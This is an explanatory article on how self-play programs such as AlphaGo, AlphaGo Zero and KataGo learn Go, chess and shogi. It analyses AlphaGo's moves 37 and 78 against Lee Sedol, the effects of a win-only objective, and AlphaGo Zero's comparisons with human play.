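# Superhuman game strategies discovered by self-play under a fixed win objective

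## How programs learn board games by playing themselves

In self-play, a game-playing program learns from the results of games against itself or its own earlier versions. Researchers had used self-play for checkers and backgammon long before DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, applied it to Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, and AlphaZero then used nearly the same method for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, made the method efficient enough for volunteers to run at home.

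These programs were trained to win, though KataGo also had a minor additional goal, and none were rewarded for style or originality. They still found strong moves that experts had thought wrong or had never considered, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee, and people have since tried to learn from them. Closely related training also left weaknesses in KataGo, which researchers later exploited by training otherwise weak opponents to beat it. Both the strong moves and the weaknesses result from what a program is rewarded for and which positions it encounters in training.

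### The rules of the three games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of an empty grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, is alive because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it, and can place only one stone per turn. Much of the fighting in Go is about whether a group can make two eyes, or link up with a living group, before the opponent surrounds it. The rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The game ends when both players pass, and each then scores a point for every stone they have on the board and every empty point they have surrounded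 (their territory). White, who moves second, receives a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points, and the half point prevents ties.

In chess, each side has sixteen pieces on an 8 by 8 board, and a player wins by attacking the enemy king so that it has no escape. Draws are common. Shogi is a relative of chess played on a 9 by 9 board. One large difference is that a captured piece changes sides, and the player who captured it can use a later turn to drop it onto an empty square. This means pieces never leave the game for good, and a new attacker can appear almost anywhere.

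All three are two-player games with no dice or hidden cards, so in principle a computer could find the best move by checking every continuation, but in practice there are far too many. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives chess about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, and Go about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game. That makes roughly 10^123 lines of play in chess and 10^360 in Go.

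### Two networks and a search

AlphaGo and its successors use neural networks to reduce the number of positions they must examine. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability of being chosen, so the program can ignore most moves. The value network estimates the expected result from a position, from −1 for a sure loss to +1 for a sure win, so the program can stop searching long before the game would end. AlphaGo used two separate networks, while the later programs combine them into one network with two outputs.

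The program combines them in a Monte Carlo tree search, or tree search for short. The search builds up a tree of possible continuations in many quick passes. Each pass starts from the current position and walks down the tree, at every step taking the move with the highest score on this formula:

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

The walk ends at a position that is not yet in the tree. The networks evaluate it, and the search adds it to the tree along with a probability for each of its moves. The search then adds one visit to every move along the path and includes the new value estimate in each move's average. AlphaGo also played a fast, crude game to the end from each new position and gave the result half the weight in the estimate. AlphaGo Zero dropped this step.

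Q is the average of all the value estimates made so far beneath a move, so it is higher for moves that have turned out well. P is the prior, the probability that the policy network gave the move before any search. N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to this move, and c is a constant that the programmers set. Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely visited. The bonus is large for a move with a high prior, shrinks as the search visits that move, and slowly grows again while the search visits other moves. As the search goes on, the choice of move depends less on the priors and more on the averages.

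In a hypothetical example of a surprising move, c is 1.1, as in KataGo. The obvious move has a prior of 0.60 and an average value of 0.10, slightly better than even. An odd-looking move has a prior of 0.01 and no visits, so its Q starts at 0, as in AlphaGo Zero. After 100 visits, all to the obvious move, the obvious move scores 0.17 and the odd one 0.11. The odd move's score keeps rising, and after about 180 visits the search tries it. The next step depends on a single estimate from the value network. If the estimate is +0.30, the search immediately visits the move again. If it is −0.20, the search does not return to the move until the position has had more than 3,000 visits, so a program limited to 1,600 visits per move never does. Tree search can therefore favor a move to which the policy network gave a low prior, but only if the value network's estimates support it.

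After the last search pass, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average estimate, because one unusually high estimate can inflate an average but not a visit count. Search effort is usually measured by the total number of visits per move.

Older chess programs instead assume the best reply at every turn, so they carry the single most extreme estimate up to the top of the tree. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the first AlphaZero paper, suggest that averaging suits neural networks better, because a network makes scattered errors and an average over many positions tends to cancel them. This seems right for scattered errors, but an error that recurs in every position beneath a move does not cancel, however many positions the search averages. The KataGo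 developers' notes on their methods describe errors of roughly this kind, where the network repeatedly misjudges the same local tactic in different branches, and a correction they added to the search in late 2020 to reduce them.

### The training cycle

The networks start with random weights and play nonsense. Training in the AlphaZero style then repeats four steps.

1. The current network plays a game against itself, with a tree search for every move of both sides.
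2. For every position, the program stores the share of visits that each move received in the search. When the game is over it also stores the result: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, from the point of view of the player to move.
3. The training process samples stored positions and adjusts the network's weights. It pushes the policy output towards the search's visit shares and the value output towards the actual result.
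4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The quantity that step 3 makes as small as possible is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

where z is the result of the game and v the value network's estimate of it, π is the visit share of each move and p the probability that the policy network gave it. The squared term punishes wrong forecasts of the result. The sum over moves is smallest when the policy network's probabilities equal the visit shares. The last term, with a small constant k, keeps the network's weights θ from growing too large.

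Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), the AlphaGo Zero paper, that a program can improve through self-play because its policy network learns to copy a search that is stronger than the network alone. The search examines the consequences of moves, so its choices are usually better than the network's first guesses. Once the network has learned to predict the search's choices, the next search starts from better guesses and gets further with the same number of visits. Meanwhile, the value network learns from games between increasingly strong players, whose results are better evidence of who was ahead. In the first games, the results are the only true information in the system. They are easiest to connect with positions near the end, and sound judgement presumably spreads backwards from there.

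The games also have to differ from each other, or the network would train on the same few positions. For the first 30 moves of each game, AlphaGo Zero chose moves at random, in proportion to how often its search had visited them. At the root of every search, it also replaced a quarter of the network's prior move probabilities with random noise, so that the search might try any legal move. A new network took over generating the self-play games only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the best network so far. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest weights.

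The cycle does not guarantee progress against every possible opponent, because the network learns only from positions that its own games reach. It can also learn to overlook a good move. If the search keeps undervaluing a tactic, the training data fill up with games that lack it, and the policy network's probability for it falls towards zero. KataGo's developers describe this problem in their notes, and they found positions in which an older network gave the correct move a prior of 0.008 per cent. They think noise helps but does not prevent the problem by itself, so KataGo now directs part of the noise at moves whose priors are tiny but still higher than those of most legal moves.

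### What people decided and what they left open

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero received. It had the rules, which its search used to play out continuations, and an exact method of scoring a finished board. Its network treated the board as a 19 by 19 image, and its training used the fact that a Go position stays equivalent when rotated or reflected. People also designed the network and the search, and chose the many numerical settings and, most importantly, the reward. AlphaZero had even less help because it could not rely on Go's symmetries, which chess and shogi lack, and it used nearly all the same settings for the three games.

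AlphaGo Zero got no credit for intermediate aims such as capturing stones, surrounding territory or making eyes, and it had no opening moves to start from. It was even allowed to fill in its own eyes, a blunder that all previous Go programs had a rule against. By contrast, Stockfish, the champion chess program that AlphaZero later beat, used human-written measures of piece value, king safety, pawn structure and much else, with weights that people tuned partly by hand. AlphaZero had to learn for itself that a queen is usually worth more than a pawn, and it could also learn that some positions are exceptions.

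AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use a win-only objective, in which the reward comes once, at the end of the game, and depends only on the result. In Go, a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. Giving up points therefore doesn't lower the reward if the program still wins, and losing by less doesn't raise it.

In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), the full AlphaZero paper, Silver, Hubert and colleagues stress how general their training method is. The networks it produces are not general, because each was trained for a single game. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the shogi network cannot play Go well.

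### Measuring strength

Papers on these programs report strength as an Elo rating. The difference D between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's expected score as 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). A player with a 200-point lead should win about three games in four, and one with a 400-point lead should win about ten games for each one lost. Ratings also show roughly how much search contributes to a program's strength. The finished AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, and 3,055 without search, when it played the move its network gave the highest probability.

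Taken literally, that Elo gap predicts one loss in about 200,000 games, far more games than anyone played. Elo treats strength as a single quantity, as if results against one opponent carried over to all others. It cannot faithfully represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues added games against human professionals to their calculation because ratings from self-play alone come out unrealistically high. A high rating against related programs is also rather weak evidence of how a program would do against an unfamiliar opponent with an odd style. KataGo's training history includes a similar warning that its ratings come mainly from matches between KataGo networks and may not carry over to other programs.

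### Four programs compared

Some of the programs come closer than others to learning to win purely through self-play. In the table, GPUs are graphics processors, the usual hardware for neural networks, and TPUs are Google's own chips for the same purpose.

| Program | Year | Human games | Training objective | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo | 2015–16 | 160,000 games (29.4 million positions) | Policy: predict the human move, then win (+1 or −1 at the end). Value: predict the winner of self-play games | 30 million self-play games for the value network; about four weeks of network training on 50 GPUs |
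| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | None | Match the search's move choices; predict the winner (+1 or −1) | 4.9 million games in 3 days; in a larger run, 29 million in 40 days |
| AlphaZero | 2017–18 | None | Match the search's move choices; predict the expected result (+1, 0 or −1) | Chess: 44 million games in 9 hours. Shogi: 24 million in 12 hours. Go: 13 days. 5,000 TPUs for self-play |
| KataGo | 2019 | None in the 2019 run | Match the choices of a search that values winning and, less strongly, score; predict the winner, the score, the owner of each point and the opponent's reply | 4.2 million games in 19 days on at most 28 GPUs |

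Unlike the other programs, AlphaGo began its training by learning from people. Its policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong players on an online Go server, and got 57 per cent of them right. It then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward at the end of each game of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Without any search, the resulting network beat the purely imitative version in more than 80 per cent of games. Yet Silver, Huang and colleagues found that the full program played better when the search took its priors from the imitative network. They suspected that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas training to win narrows the network's choices to a single move. The value network learned from positions in the stronger network's games against itself. A move's prior in AlphaGo is therefore an estimate of how likely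 a strong human would be to play it, while the evaluations that could override the prior came mostly from self-play.

The AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol was a later version of the one in that paper. It had larger networks, and its value network learned from fast games played by the whole program, including its search. DeepMind repeated this process several times, a step towards the training cycle of AlphaGo Zero.

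KataGo departs from the pure case in another way. It starts from random play and uses the same kind of cycle, but Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained it on more than the result of each game. The result provides only one bit of information after hundreds of moves, and it doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged. KataGo's network therefore also learns to predict who will own each point at the end, the final score, and the opponent's reply. When Wu removed the ownership and score predictions from a two-day test run, the program needed roughly 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. The network is also given some precomputed facts about the position, such as how many liberties a group has.

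The auxiliary predictions only help the network learn, but another change affects KataGo's objective. Its search maximises the result plus a smaller term for the score, with a weight of 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The score term compares the final margin with the margin the network currently expects, and it flattens out for large differences. On a full-sized board, at the later weight, finishing ten points better than expected is worth about as much as six percentage points of winning chance. Wu wanted a program that people could use to analyse their games and that would play sensibly when far ahead or far behind, which a win-only objective does not reward. Since the policy network learns from the search, its priors also come to favour moves that gain points. Because of the score term, KataGo is weaker evidence of what the win signal alone can find, though it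 is still good evidence of what self-play can find without human strategy.

Eric Jang, who set out to build a rival to KataGo, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that most people who train against a Go program use KataGo. Its network has continued to train in a public run since November 2020, and volunteers had contributed more than 106 million games to the run by late 2026. In August 2026, KataGo's developers began to move the run to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. This later training relies less purely on self-play than the 2019 training did, because the developers started experimenting with outside data in the spring of 2020.

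Wu also did more than DeepMind to show the program unusual situations. KataGo trains on boards from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19, with varying rules and komi. One game in twenty gives Black extra moves at the start, and another one in twenty branches off into a strange opening. In 2.5 per cent of positions, KataGo tries an alternative move, often a poor one, so that the network learns how to answer it. Wu wanted KataGo to be useful for reviewing amateur games, in which both sides make mistakes. But the alternative moves come from KataGo's own policy network or from chance, not from an opponent looking for its weaknesses.

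## AlphaGo against Lee Sedol: moves 37 and 78

AlphaGo, which was trained first on human games and then on games against itself, played five games against Lee Sedol in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. Each side had two hours per game, followed by three one-minute overtime periods. White received a komi of 7.5 points, and the prize was a million dollars. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, sat across the board from Lee and placed the program's stones.

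Lee expected to win easily, and the public evidence supported this. In October 2015 AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, but Fan was a 2-dan professional and Lee held the top rank of 9 dan. Silver and colleagues report in the first AlphaGo paper that Fan also won two of five faster, informal games.

By March the program was much stronger. It won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth, and every game ended in resignation. Google wrote just after the match that the 4–1 score had surprised its team. According to a developer's remark that a player relayed in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19, DeepMind ran the same version in all five games, so the version that found move 37 also played badly in game 4.

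### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in game 2. With move 36, Lee placed a white stone on the right side of the board, on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo answered with move 37 on the fifth line, diagonally next to Lee's stone. Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, so the opponent typically gains territory along the side while the attacker gains stones that face the centre and help in later fights.

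Players normally play a shoulder hit on the fourth line, against a stone on the third. A row of stones on the third line encloses two lines of points along the edge, and a row on the fourth encloses three. Go teaching held that a shoulder hit on the fifth line gives the opponent too much territory for the influence it gains.

Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional commentating in English, put the stone on the demonstration board, then moved it elsewhere, apparently thinking the move had been relayed incorrectly. He later called it creative and unique. Fan Hui called it beautiful and said he had never seen a human play such a move. Other professionals were less impressed at first. A poster in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* mentioned seeing comments that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at it, though that is hearsay. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, called it "a rare and intriguing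 shoulder hit" and also admired Lee's answer.

Lee took about 15 minutes to reply. After the game he told reporters that he had never felt ahead and that AlphaGo's play was nearly perfect, according to Motherboard. Google DeepMind's current page about AlphaGo quotes him as saying later that he had thought it was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but that this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

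The move had no immediate result. Lee pushed up beside the new stone, AlphaGo extended towards the centre, and two moves later the program played in the lower left corner. From move 63 onwards, it built on its two stones on the right side. Meanwhile, a long fight in the lower left spread into the centre. By moves 112 and 113, the players were placing stones only two lines away from AlphaGo's extension, which reduced White's room in the centre.

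Google DeepMind calls the move "pivotal", which is hard to establish from the game record. A stone near the middle of the board tends to end up close to a fight, so its usefulness 75 moves later doesn't prove the program foresaw that fight. According to An, the lead changed hands several times before the endgame. The American Go E-Journal reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the program was confident of winning from about the midpoint, when the professional commentators still could not tell who was ahead.

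### One in ten thousand

The best-known figure about move 37 is its estimated "1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". The earliest published source appears to be Google's post from just after the match, which based the estimate on the team's own data. People often misreport the figure, which is neither AlphaGo's chance of playing the move nor its confidence that the move was good. AlphaGo plays the move that its search has visited most, so move 37 had more visits than any other move by the end of the search.

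Google DeepMind now gives move 37 a one in ten thousand chance "of being used" without saying by whom, so a reader could easily but mistakenly conclude that AlphaGo had taken a wild gamble.

Google's post doesn't explain the calculation, but the estimate almost certainly came from the policy network that DeepMind had trained to predict human moves. The network had learned that people avoid such moves, so it gave this one about a thirtieth of the probability it would have in a random choice among the roughly 325 empty points on the board.

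The figure of one in ten thousand is best read as "almost never" rather than as an exact probability. The people in the training data were mostly strong amateurs, and checking a probability this small would take many thousands of comparable positions.

### What AlphaGo learned from people

AlphaGo used human games in two places. The first was the policy network that supplied the priors. Silver and colleagues trained it on games from the KGS server between players ranked 6 to 9 dan, more than a third of which were handicap games. They set aside a million positions for testing and trained the network on the rest in all eight rotations and reflections. Training raised the probability the network gave to the move the person had played, whether or not that person won the game.

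The fast policy that played games out to the end during the search also learned from human games, using eight million positions from another server, Tygem. It predicted only 24 per cent of human moves, but it chose a move in two millionths of a second, compared with three thousandths for the policy network.

The policy network's self-play stage took only one day and 1.28 million games. It produced a stronger network, which then generated the value network's training games.

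DeepMind had first tried to train the value network on human games, but the network memorised them because neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical and share one result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. When DeepMind instead used 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234.

How DeepMind generated these positions may help explain move 37. The human-trained network played the opening moves up to a randomly chosen point. The program then made one legal move at random, stored the resulting position, and let the stronger network finish the game to see who won. The value network therefore trained on millions of positions that came right after a move no sensible player would choose. Most of those moves were surely terrible, but the network had to learn to recognize the exceptions.

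That version beat Fan. For the Lee match, the value network learned from games played by the whole program instead. In the Methods section of the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues also list longer training, 48 TPUs and wider networks, with 256 feature maps per layer instead of 192. The program's rating rose from 3,144 to 3,739, a gap that predicts a score of about 97 per cent against the earlier version.

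None of the listed changes replaced the human-trained priors, and the paper describes the two versions as similar in most other respects. Move 37 is therefore not a case of pure self-play. The part of AlphaGo that imitated people counted against the move, and evaluations that came largely from self-play had to outweigh it. This conflict makes the example stronger, because the same program contained both a prediction of human play and an evaluation based on winning, and the two differed on the move. However, the example is weakened by the fact that human games also shaped the fast play-outs and, at least in the published version, the openings of the value network's training games.

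### How a search overrules its prior

The selection formula, Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n), shows how AlphaGo could play a move with such a low prior. In this illustrative example, only c = 5 comes from the published program. A familiar move has a prior of 0.3 and an average value of 0.10, which means a 55 per cent chance of winning. An unlikely move has a prior of 0.0001 and no visits, so its average starts at 0. For simplicity, every visit so far has gone to the familiar move.

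| Visits to the position | Score of the familiar move | Score of the unlikely move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.10 + 0.015 = 0.115 | 0 + 0.050 = 0.050 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 + 0.005 = 0.105 | 0 + 0.158 = 0.158 |

At 10,000 visits the search still chooses the familiar move. The unlikely move's score overtakes the familiar move's at about 46,000 visits, and the search then tries it for the first time. If it were still untried at 100,000 visits, its score would be well ahead.

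If the positions after the unlikely move average 0.16, a 58 per cent chance of winning, the move now has a higher value than the familiar one even without its bonus, and the search gives it all further visits. After 100,000 visits in total, it has about 54,000 and the familiar move about 46,000, so the program plays the unlikely move. If the positions average only 0.04, the search returns to the unlikely move just once, at about 69,000 visits, and the program plays the familiar one.

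In the example, an advantage of three percentage points is enough to overcome a tiny prior. This suggests that move 37 did not need a very high value to overcome its own prior, contrary to Bailey's (2017) reasoning in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* A tiny prior mainly delays the first visit, and a program that searches long enough still finds the move.

Bailey also concludes that AlphaGo might easily not have played the move, and the arithmetic supports this. In the real program, half of each estimate came from a single fast play-out, which counted as +1 or −1. If the first play-out after the unlikely move had ended in a loss, the move's average would have started at −0.42 in this example, and the search would not have returned to it for more than four million visits. The real search was more complicated, because AlphaGo kept the useful part of its search tree between turns and continued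 searching while Lee was thinking, and the published version also rescaled the policy network's probabilities before using them as priors. Still, luck could decide whether the search properly explored a good move with a tiny prior.

The self-play value network is the likelier source of the move, but the published information isn't enough to determine how much the value network and the play-outs each contributed. Bailey credits the value network because the play-out policy imitated people, but the play-outs could also have favored the move. A play-out begins with the stone already on the board, and human-like play could well lead to a win from there, even if a human-like player wouldn't have chosen the move.

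### What later programs make of the move

Stronger programs also rate move 37 as good. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), an analysis with KataGo, found that KataGo would make one other exchange first and then play the same shoulder hit. A recent KataGo network gives the move a prior of about 25 per cent, and its estimate of who is winning barely changes over move 37 and the next few moves. Other moves score about as well, and some analyses put the shoulder hit slightly behind the best option. Lee's reply was also sound.

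The figures of 0.01 and 25 per cent measure different things. AlphaGo's policy network predicted what people would play, while KataGo's predicts what a strong search would choose. KataGo's figure still shows that finding the move requires no deep calculation. The sequences that follow are fairly easy to foresee. The hard part is judging how much the resulting stones will be worth over the next 50 or 100 moves, and self-play can train a network to do this without searching ahead.

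These findings have led some players to doubt that the move deserves its fame. It didn't swing the game, Black had alternatives, and a top professional can also play shoulder hits that most strong amateurs would never consider. An called it "rare" rather than unprecedented.

A strong program's evaluation already assumes good play from both sides, so even a perfect move barely changes it, and only mistakes change it much. This weakens the objection about the swing. The existence of equally good alternatives is a better objection, because a player who rejected the shoulder hit would have lost little or nothing in this game. Still, experts had a rule against a perfectly playable move, and some of them took it for a blunder when they saw it. That shows a real gap in human knowledge, but it falls well short of upending "centuries of traditional wisdom", as Google DeepMind says the move did.

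### Move 78

Lee had already lost the match when he played White in game 4. AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game, and Lee needed a gain in the centre, where Black's stones nearly surrounded a group of his. With move 78 he placed a stone at L11, directly between two black stones. This is an ordinary tactic called a wedge, but the surrounding stones made its consequences hard to work out. AlphaGo replied diagonally below Lee's stone, at K10. Lee's group broke out, and AlphaGo's position collapsed.

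In the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016), Redmond calls the wedge at move 78 "really brilliant" and says it enabled Lee to win. Gu Li reportedly called it divine. Lee was puzzled by the praise. He told the press conference that he had expected the position to be easier, had feared another defeat, and had played the move because he could find nothing else.

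Many professionals soon concluded that the wedge should not have worked. In another Life in 19x19 thread, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, the amateur player apetresc (2016) asked on the day of the game what would have happened if Black had replied at L10, right next to the wedge. Other posters collected the professional verdicts. Kim Myungwan (9-dan) and Zhang Dongyue (5-dan) found nothing that worked for White after L10, and Cho Hyeyeon (9-dan) also thought the wedge failed. An posted the sequence he considered strongest for Black, which Kim had also found and judged not good enough for White.

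A few amateurs suggested ways for White to fight on after L10, with some compensation at the top and on the right, so the game might have remained close. But move 78 probably doesn't rescue the group against the best reply. It was still a good practical choice, because Lee was losing and chose the line in which the correct answer was hardest to find. An admitted that he hadn't seen L10 while watching, and the broadcast analyses by Gu and by Ke Jie, another leading Chinese professional, didn't cover it either, according to later posts in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*.

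### Why AlphaGo went wrong

Hassabis tweeted during the game that the mistake was move 79 and that the program's evaluation reflected it only around move 87. He said in an interview that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of the wedge at less than one in ten thousand. Google's post gives the same figure for move 78 as for move 37.

A low prior for the wedge explains why AlphaGo didn't anticipate it, since the search would have spent almost no visits on it beforehand. With more visits, AlphaGo might have avoided the wedge by playing differently at move 77. Once Lee had played the wedge, its prior no longer mattered, but AlphaGo still had to choose a reply. One forum poster suggested that the earlier lack of search affected this choice, because AlphaGo normally reuses its analysis of the opponent's move and here had almost none to reuse.

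A chart that a poster cites in the thread shows that AlphaGo answered the wedge in about a minute, its usual time, and slowed down only at move 87. A human player would normally stop to think after such a surprise. The published version of AlphaGo searched longer when its most-visited move was not the one with the highest average value, and an unexpected move by the opponent did not by itself trigger this.

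More time might not have helped AlphaGo. Its evaluation stayed high for eight moves while its position got worse, which suggests that it misjudged the positions as well as searching too little. The wedge at move 78 led to a sequence in which only one exact order of moves worked. Averaging over many lines of play handles such sequences badly, because a single refutation can have little effect on the average when the other lines go well. The best Go programs are still weakest in sharp fights like this, and professionals occasionally outcalculate them there, but nobody outplays them at gradually building up small advantages. Move 37 belongs to that gradual kind of play and move 78 to the sharp kind, although the policy network considered both equally unlikely.

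Lee said afterwards that he had found weaknesses in the software (Janjevic, 2016, *Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo*). Commentators on Korean television had noticed that he was playing differently than he would against a person. However, he lost game 5 to the same program, so he had not found a reliable way to beat it. Researchers later found a reliable way to beat another program, KataGo, by training opponents against it.

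### Careless when ahead, desperate when behind

After its evaluation fell in game 4, AlphaGo played several bad moves that made its position worse. These moves resulted partly from its objective, which ignores the margin of victory. AlphaGo would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by 20 points.

When the program is far ahead, this makes its moves look slack. Commentators took AlphaGo's move 167 in game 2 for a clear mistake that gave Lee a chance, but An suggested reading it as a declaration of victory. A starker example came in May 2017, when five leading Chinese professionals played as a team against a later version. Near the end, the team set a small trap to gain a point or two, and the program gave them far more than that and still won, according to *AlphaGo*, a collection of game records hosted by CWI, the Dutch institute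 for mathematics and computer science.

Such moves may be more or less arbitrary choices rather than deliberate trades of points for safety. If every reasonable move wins 99 per cent of the time, the differences between the estimated win rates are smaller than the errors in them, so the program may choose a move that gives away five points more than another.

The margins in AlphaGo's later games fit this. Early in 2017, a version called AlphaGo Master completed 60 straight wins in fast online games against top professionals. According to the CWI records, only 14 of these games went to a final count, and the program won eight of them by 2.5 points or less. These numbers overstate the effect somewhat, because people resign lopsided games and play close ones to the end. But losing to AlphaGo by half a point was not evidence that a player had nearly won.

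Because AlphaGo ignored the score margin, it could sacrifice territory for even the faintest chance of a win when it was behind. A human player taking such a gamble sets a trap that the opponent might plausibly miss. AlphaGo instead estimated its chances against its own simulated opponent, which played weakly in the fast play-outs. A threat with one obvious answer would earn a few false wins from play-outs in which the simulated opponent failed to answer it. Those wins may be enough to rank the threat above a solid move that leads to a slow but certain defeat. An exchange that the opponent must answer also delays the bad outcome, moving it to a part of the game that the search examines less closely.

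Lee answered the threats, so moves like these only used up AlphaGo's remaining chances. apetresc described the program as throwing away all the potential left in its position. AlphaGo resigned after move 180. The published version resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below 10 per cent. If the match version used the same threshold, it played on for more than 90 moves after the first alarm because its estimate was still above 10 per cent.

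## AlphaGo Zero: learning Go without human games

The AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol took its priors from human games, so it is hard to say how much of move 37 came from self-play. AlphaGo Zero avoids this problem because it was trained without human games.

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, with 1,600 visits, or about 0.4 seconds, per move. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. The second run lasted 40 days and used a network twice as deep. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 straight games against professionals, by 89 games to 11.

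AlphaGo Zero played these matches on a single machine with 4 TPUs, while the Lee version used 48. Training took far more hardware. DeepMind used 64 GPUs to adjust the network's weights and other machines to play the games. The first run must have had about 1,100 games going at once, given 0.4 seconds per move and roughly 150 moves per game.

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score against the Lee version is weaker evidence for learning without human games than it looks, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues compared several network designs on the same set of self-play games. Switching to a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, gained more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks gained about 600 more. Master had both improvements, but its training started from human games. It was rated 4,858, compared with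 3,739 for the Lee version and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, so most of the gain appeared in a program that still had human help. The match against Master is a fairer test of learning without human games, though Master also used handcrafted inputs and fast play-outs, which AlphaGo Zero did not.

### The same network trained on human games

For a more direct comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as the one from the three-day run, to predict human moves on the KGS server. They then tested both networks on professional games.

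| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 days (larger network) | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The error is a mean squared error, scaled so that rating every position as even would give an error of 0.25. The self-play networks were worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting who would win. One sentence in the manuscript gives the opposite result for winners, but the manuscript's table contradicts it. The self-play program overtook the human-trained one in playing strength within 24 hours and ended up much stronger.

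Part of the reason may be that the human-trained network was trained to copy people's moves, including their mistakes, while the self-play network was trained to copy a stronger search. The comparison does not isolate this difference. The KGS players were mostly amateurs, self-play supplied far more games, and training on the human games gave winner prediction only a hundredth of the usual weight, to keep the network from memorising results.

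Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different" from human play. The move predictions alone are weak evidence for this. AlphaGo Zero matched professionals' moves only about five percentage points less often than a network trained to imitate people, which itself missed nearly half of them. These figures fit better with a program that often agrees with professionals and gains its advantage in the remaining positions. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in Facebook's open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero. Its agreement with professional moves levelled off at about 46 per cent early in training, while its strength kept growing.

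### Old and new corner sequences

Corners are the easiest place to compare the program with human theory, because players have catalogued joseki, the established corner sequences, in great detail. Silver and colleagues identified five professional joseki that AlphaGo Zero found for itself: the small avalanche, the attach and draw back, the knight's move pincer, the 5-3 point press and the pincer 3-3 point. The paper records the hour at which each first appeared in a self-play game. A single appearance does not show that the program preferred a sequence, however, and none of the five ever exceeded a frequency of 0.4 per cent.

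After 10 hours of training, the sequence AlphaGo Zero played most often was a weak corner move, apparently on the 1-1 point, the very corner of the board. At 47 hours, it was an invasion at the 3-3 point that is also common in professional games. The program later dropped this line for a new variation, which the paper's charts seem to label "3-3 point knight's move".

AlphaGo Zero also learned most of the broader ideas that people teach, including life and death, influence, territory and the endgame. In *Nature*, alongside Singh's *A big step for AI* (2017), Andy Okun and Andrew Jackson of the American Go Association observed that its openings and endgames had converged with human ones, and concluded that centuries of human play had not been wholly wrong. That seems fair, because AlphaGo Zero had no human games to copy, whereas Master's use of human joseki could be left over from its training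 data.

The programs also contradicted human theory on the 3-3 invasion. Go players name points near a corner by their distance from the two edges. Suppose Black has a stone on the 4-4 point, a common opening move. White invades at 3-3, diagonally between that stone and the corner. Black blocks on one side, and White extends along the edge to make room for a group that Black can't capture. White takes the corner but leaves Black with a wall of stones facing the rest of the board.

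Teachers discouraged this invasion early in the game because the wall has so much empty board to work with. They recommended it mainly when Black already had stones along both sides, which left White no good way to approach from outside. Lin (2017) writes in *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* that people would "undoubtedly" have ridiculed an early invasion of a lone 4-4 stone. A writer for the American Go Association thought a strong player would have laughed at it and a teacher would have screamed.

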